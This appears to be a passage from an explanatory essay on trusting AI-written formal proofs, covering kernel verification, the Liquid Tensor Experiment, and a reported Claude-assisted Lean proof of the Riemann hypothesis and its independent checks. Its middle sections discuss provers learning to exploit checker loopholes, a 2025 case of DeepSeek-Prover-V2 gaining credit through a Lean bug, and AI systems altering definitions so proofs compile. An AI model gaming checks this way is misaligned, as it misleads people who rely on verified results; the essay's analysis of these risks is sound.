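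The Liquid Tensor Experiment formalized a theorem that Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem is a central result about "liquid vector spaces", which belong to a new framework for treating analysis with the tools of algebra. Viana writes in a newspaper column that the proof was so intricate that neither the reviewers nor Scholze could be sure it was right. In December 2020 Scholze publicly challenged people to formalize it. A group led by Johan Commelin began the work in Lean, reached its first major milestone about six months later, and finished on 14 July 2022, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022).

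The check gave Scholze the assurance he wanted, and he also learned why his proof worked. When he issued the challenge, he did not understand why the argument had to leave the real numbers and pass through a ring of series with integer coefficients. He wrote in June 2021 that he realized why when he saw that the formalizers had to prove a good deal of convex geometry: the step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers. Commelin also found that a simpler, explicit construction could replace a complicated one the original proof relied on.

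Much of this came from how the group worked. Its members asked Scholze about steps they could not fill in and kept a readable plan of the proof beside the code. The published plan, *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Scholze, 2023), is based on his lecture notes, which Commelin and Patrick Massot edited and expanded. In the Fermat run, AI agents filled in the steps, and people did not have to work through them. If the 13 million lines contain a simplification like Commelin's, someone still has to find it and explain it to other mathematicians.

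## Trusting results written by AI

Referees rarely judge a long proof on its text alone. They give an author known to be careful the benefit of the doubt on a tedious calculation, and they seldom open a manuscript in which an unknown author claims to have settled a famous conjecture. AI models have no comparable reputation, and their writing sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

A machine check is supposed to make the author irrelevant. The argument has three steps:

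1. Whether a text is a valid derivation depends only on the text and the rules of the logic.
2. A correct kernel decides this by testing the text against the rules, and it receives no other information.
3. It therefore gives the same verdict on the same text whoever wrote it. Anyone who would believe the verdict on a careful mathematician's proof has equal reason to believe it on an AI model's.

The argument is sound for derivations. It also answers the worry, raised in the Hindustan Times, that having one computer mark another's homework sounds circular. A language model produces text that resembles good mathematics, so its typical mistake is a false step that looks right. A kernel tests only whether each step follows a rule, regardless of how the step looks.

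The second step assumes that the kernel is correct. If the kernel has an undiscovered bug, it still accepts or rejects a given text regardless of who wrote it, but the chance that the text exploits the bug depends on the author. Suppose that one file in a billion from ordinary mathematicians happens to trigger the bug, compared with one in a thousand from a system that searches for such bugs. Acceptance by the kernel is then much weaker evidence for a proof from that system. Knowing more about the author would help a reader, but rechecking the proof with other kernels helps more, because the author matters only if there is a bug to exploit.

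### What the author still controls

The argument does not extend to the statement or its definitions. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny, demonstrates this with seven small Lean files that all build. One is a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Two of the six tricks use an axiom or a placeholder, which `#print axioms` exposes. Another skips the kernel, so a replay exposes it. The remaining three use misleading definitions or types. They pass every kernel, including nanoda, and a reader can catch them only by reading the statement and the definitions behind it.

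When people use AI, one system often writes the statement, the definitions and the proof. If it can't prove the theorem, it may revise a definition until the proof compiles. A system whose only measure of success is a file that compiles has no incentive to check whether the new definition has made the theorem trivial. Mathematicians revise definitions too, but a person who knows the subject will usually notice this problem.

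The author also decides what to report. A kernel checks the theorem in the file, not the paper's title or the press release, so a paper can announce a proof of a famous conjecture when its Lean file proves only a corollary. Xena therefore recommends treating AI-written Lean code as an important signal that needs some tests before anyone relies on it.

### Training against the checker

A prover rewarded for every accepted proof will learn to use whatever the checker accepts. A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a prover finds a valid proof in 1% of its honest attempts, and 0.1% of all its attempts initially use a loophole that makes the checker accept anything. Suppose also that after each round of training, the prover uses each approach in proportion to how many accepted proofs it produced in the last round. Because the loophole always works, each round multiplies the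 odds in its favour by 100. Its share of all attempts rises from 0.1% to about 9%, then to 91%, then to 99.9%.

The figures are invented, and real training changes a prover more gradually. But the example shows that a prover can learn to cheat even if neither it nor its developers intend this. It only has to find the loophole once, and the loophole has to succeed more often than honest proofs.

In at least one documented case, in 2025, a bug in Lean's interface let DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, get credit for problems it had not solved. The bug was outside the kernel, so it was not a soundness bug, but the prover's training depended on all of the software, not just the kernel.

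Breitner, who created con-leche, wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which a person made an agent look sneaky. The DeepSeek case doesn't contradict this, because he was discussing agents that decide to look for a bug instead of writing the proof, and training can favour a loophole without any such decision. His experience is reassuring about published proofs, but it is weaker evidence about training runs inside companies, which outsiders seldom see.

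Developers can keep one checker out of training and use it only on finished proofs. A proof that exploits a loophole in the training checker will probably fail the held-out one. If developers later add the held-out checker to the reward, passing it becomes weaker evidence that a proof is correct, because the prover has been trained against it.

Training can also reward a prover for exploiting mistakes in problem statements. If some practice problems have contradictory hypotheses, a prover that first looks for a contradiction will solve them easily. This is a reasonable strategy, but it makes the prover especially good at solving misstated problems.

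### Which successes to doubt

Publishing the one success from a hundred runs of an experiment gives weak evidence, but a proof that the kernel accepts after 99 failed attempts is still a proof, provided the statement stayed the same throughout. Across a large collection of problems, a prover will succeed most easily on those that a mistake has made easier than intended, so misstated problems will be overrepresented among its successes.

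Suppose a collection contains 1,000 formal statements of open problems, and 30 of them are misstated in a way that makes them easier. A weak prover solves half of the misstated ones and 1% of the other 970. A strong prover also solves half of the misstated ones, but 30% of the rest.

| | Weak prover | Strong prover |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated problems solved | 15 | 15 |
| Faithful problems solved | 9.7 | 291 |
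| Share of successes that are on misstated problems | 61% | 5% |

All these numbers are invented, but a formula shows which of them matter:

odds that a success is on a misstated problem = (30 / 970) × (success rate on misstated problems / success rate on faithful ones)

For the weak prover the second ratio is 50, so the odds are about 1.55 to 1, or 61%. For the strong prover the ratio is about 1.7, so the odds fall to about 0.05 to 1, or 5%.

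When an AI system was reported to have solved an open problem in 2025, readers had good reason to check the statement before admiring the proof. Provers couldn't yet solve many hard problems, so they could be expected to produce results like the solution of Erdős problem 124, which answered the easier of two questions published under that number. By late 2026 provers were much stronger, so a typical success deserved more confidence, even if none of the statements had been corrected.

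However, both provers have 15 misleading successes. A reviewer of the weak prover's 25 successes will find a misstatement in more than half of them, and will stay alert. A reviewer of the strong prover's 306 will find one in about every 20, and may stop looking before finding them all.

The share of misleading successes also depends on how carefully people wrote the statements. In the *Annals* project, 22% of the statements were wrong even after their authors had reviewed them. If 22% of the 1,000 problems were misstated in a way that made them easier to prove, the strong prover would solve 110 of those 220 and 234 of the other 780, so about a third of its successes would be misleading. That estimate is probably too high, because many misstatements make a theorem false or harder to prove.

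Even a strong prover can solve few of the hardest problems. Suppose it can solve only one in a thousand of the most famous conjectures when they are stated faithfully, but half of any that are misstated. If 3% were misstated, about 94% of its successes would be on misstated problems. For that share to fall to 5%, only about one in ten thousand could be misstated. A solution to a famous conjecture is therefore credible only if experts have checked the conjecture's formal statement far more thoroughly than people check an ordinary benchmark problem.

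### Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began work in earnest on 6 October, made the crucial breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods, and extended the proof to a more general hypothesis the next day. He published no paper. The proof is 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and Alpöge acknowledges that it uses methods outside his field that he doesn't fully understand.

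Anyone who judged the proof by its author had reasons for caution. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the announcement came a day after the company's stock-market flotation, as ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* notes. He also said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he admitted that this was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In a post quoted in Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he explained that since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, "I went off the Lean to lengthmaxx". A referee might have objected to this behaviour, but it had no effect on the derivation.

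In *RH Lean proof*, Sutherland (2026) kept a public log of the checks he ran. The table gives their status, with times in UTC. The last two rows use his update of 22 November, as reported in the Russian article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

| Check | What it read | Result | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Source code | 175,187 files, no errors | 20 Nov, 16:43 |
| Official kernel, file by file | Compiled files | Accepted all | 20 Nov, about 18:17 |
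| nanoda | Exported proof | Accepted | 20 Nov, 19:05 |
| con-leche, newest version | Exported proof | Accepted | 20 Nov, 21:19 |
| con-leche, statement comparison | Exported proof and challenge | All five theorems match | 20 Nov, 21:19 |
| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all | 20 Nov, about 21:55 |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Exported proof | Declined | 20 Nov |
| Official kernel | Exported proof | No verdict yet | Still running on 22 Nov |
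| Comparator, whole procedure | Exported proof and challenge | Statements and axioms passed, kernels running | Still running on 22 Nov |

The second column, which shows what each checker reads, matters as much as the results. In January 2026, a malformed number hidden in a compiled file fooled tools that load such files directly. The file-by-file replay and the lean4lean run read compiled files, so they protect less against this kind of trick. Nanoda and con-leche read the export, which is 61.6 gigabytes of text with no code to run. By the evening of 20 November, two kernels had accepted the proof in that form.

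The two shipped verified checkers declined the proof because it contains a reflexive inductive type that they did not support. A type is reflexive if one of its constructors takes a function that returns members of the type itself, as when a tree has one branch for every natural number. Declining a proof leaves open whether it is correct. The newest con-leche supports the type, and its soundness proof is meant to rule out a mistake in the addition. Without that verification, a checker that accepts what its predecessor declined would deserve some suspicion.

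Lean4lean initially reached its step limit and did not finish checking five files, because they leave long calculations to the kernel. It accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The limit only determines when the program stops, so raising it cannot make a wrong step acceptable.

On 21 November, one day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which expresses "full confidence" that it is correct. They list the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party programs among the checkers that had accepted the export. Sutherland's run of the official kernel on the export was still going the next day. The communities may have relied on someone else's faster run, but they give no times. This matters little, because the official kernel had already accepted every file separately.

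Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export. ENTER.CO reports that one of them rebuilt it on a machine without a network connection and reproduced the export byte for byte. This establishes that the published source code produces the file that the kernels checked. The theorem doesn't depend on that, because the kernels' check would be worth just as much if the export had come from an anonymous source.

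### Claude's part in the checking

Claude wrote the proof and, under Breitner's supervision, the checker con-leche. Sutherland and Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The circularity worry is more serious here than in its general form, because one company's model wrote the proof, wrote a checker and ran the tests.

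Other evidence avoids this circularity at each point. Claude did not write nanoda. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean have all accepted the soundness proof for con-leche. An agent could in principle misreport the result of a run, but Sutherland published his logs, the files he checked, and the commands for repeating the work. According to his page, the fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes less than four minutes on 64 processor threads. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, started again from Alpöge's archive, using the university's own servers. His compilation, axiom listing, kernel replay and nanoda run all finished without errors on 21 November.

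More checkers have since accepted the original proof. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* mentions Tenet, written in C#, and tenet-jvm, written in Java. The official kernel and nanoda are written in other languages, but the names Tenet and tenet-jvm suggest that these two checkers are related.

### Its axioms

The proof's five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Sutherland also searched all the loaded code for axioms, including parts that the theorems don't use. He found 15, all declared in Lean's own core.

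The list of axioms also shows that the proof doesn't exploit one known bug. The proof uses Lean 4.33.1, which has the fixes for the three kernel bugs that Selsam found but still has the string bug behind the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof that exploited the string bug would depend on an extra axiom, and this one doesn't.

On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number fields. These functions are counterparts of the zeta function for number systems larger than the rational numbers. The extension is less secure than the original result because its Lean code declares three axioms of its own, which stand for published theorems that nobody has formalized. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check on 30 November confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly those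 three. Somebody still has to compare each axiom with the published theorem it stands for.

### Its statement

According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, the whole claim is contained in two short files. One defines four propositions, and the other proves them along with the Riemann hypothesis as already defined in Mathlib.

In Mathlib's definition, which Sutherland reproduces in his log, the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third excludes s = 1, where Mathlib's zeta function has a value that nobody chose. The ½ appears in the file as `1 / 2`, which would be 0 in Lean's natural numbers. Here it is one half because the real part of s is a real number, so the elaborator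 uses division of real numbers.

Nobody could have adapted this definition to suit the proof, because mathlib's contributors added the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis years earlier. They included it "just for fun", according to the description of the change, *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. Experts then found and discussed the problem at s = 1, and Loeffler and Stoll described the definition in a paper. The definition has therefore had the kind of scrutiny that a solution to a famous problem requires.

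A submission could still have included an altered copy of Mathlib in which `riemannZeta` meant something else. Sutherland compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones and found them identical. Community members also wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and both comparator and con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the one in that file. The exported challenge, with everything its five statements depend on, is about 175 times smaller than the exported proof.

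Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could still have a flaw that everybody has missed. One test is to derive from the formal hypothesis a statement that doesn't mention the zeta function, such as Lagarias's inequality. A reader can check the formal statement of the inequality without understanding Mathlib's zeta function, then use Lagarias's published argument to conclude that the Riemann hypothesis holds in its usual sense. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland tested whether the proof also yields statements equivalent to the hypothesis, and Root.cz reports that people have verified some of its concrete consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. A theorem that was true only because of a default value would be unlikely to have the right consequences for primes.

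The other four theorems have had less scrutiny. They include the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function but multiply the nth term of its series by a number that depends on the remainder when n is divided by some fixed number. The joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities covers only the Riemann hypothesis itself, and Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that this was still the case on 26 November. The kernels accepted all five theorems, but the four additional statements came with the proof, so experts had not spent years examining them. Rubinstein has published an explanation of why these statements mean what they should.

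### The shortened proof

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a much shorter version that he wrote with colleagues and Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, or about 300,000 in an edition meant to be easier to read. According to ITHome, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory can compile the new version in an hour or two.

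Little of the original's length was unused code. Volunteers had tried deleting everything that the final theorems don't refer to, but this removed only about 8% of the code, and what remained never compiled. They also found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the proof, while the rest built the mathematical tools for it. Sernau replaced the definitions with their full contents to get one long, flat proof. He then simplified that proof and packed it back into definitions. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

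Rubinstein finished checking the 76,000-line edition on 26 November. Comparator confirmed the five statements, and all six kernels that come with Lean, including con-ron and lean4lean, accepted the proof after five hours. His servers don't allow comparator's sandbox, so he ran comparator without it, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

The rewriting adds evidence beyond the earlier checks. If the original proof had depended on an obscure kernel bug, the rewriting would probably have removed that dependence or exposed the bug, since the new proof reaches many of the same results by different code. The rewriting also supports the fidelity of the statement. If a default value had made the formal hypothesis easy to prove, Claude would probably have found the easy route while working hard to shorten the proof, and the result would be far shorter than 76,000 lines. Neither inference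 is conclusive, because Claude wrote both versions and started the second from the first.

### What the checks left open

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formalized proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet, ENTER.CO reports. According to ITHome, the shortened version's documentation includes a similar warning that no mathematician has read that version all the way through.

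People have made progress on the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well:

1. The estimate concerns certain weighted sums over the prime numbers up to x. In some ranges of x, which can start as far out as one likes, a combination of these sums never rises above roughly the square root of x.
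2. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than ½ would push such sums higher than that, so there is no such zero.
3. The nontrivial zeros lie symmetrically about the line with real part ½. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left, and all of them are on it.

A kernel has separately checked that the hypothesis follows from the estimate. The estimate is the difficult part. It uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, along with several other advanced theories.

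The two accounts written for mathematicians both leave the main estimate unproved. Rubinstein's 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality for a weighted sum over prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that builds on Rubinstein's exposition and Sernau's simplification, but she states that she does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs. Either account may help a mathematician see why the estimate would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for the estimate itself.

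Longer accounts cover more of the proof. Root.cz mentions two, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, both written with much help from AI and without a full independent human review. According to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, a team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform to write an account of the entire proof within days. Slijepčević considers the clearer logical structure the team gave the argument more important than the translation.

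Such translations reverse the usual fidelity problem, because the Lean proof is the reliable version and no kernel can confirm that the prose matches it. A reader who finds a gap in the prose can't tell at first whether the translator left something out or explained a sound step badly. If the reader can find the corresponding place in the Lean code, they can at least check whether the step has a proof.

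James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2022, was "super excited" about the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each Millennium Prize problem, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Even if a journal had published the proof in December 2026, the institute could not have considered an award before December 2028. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but told the BBC, "The rules of the prize were drawn up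 in a pre-AI era". The institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize.
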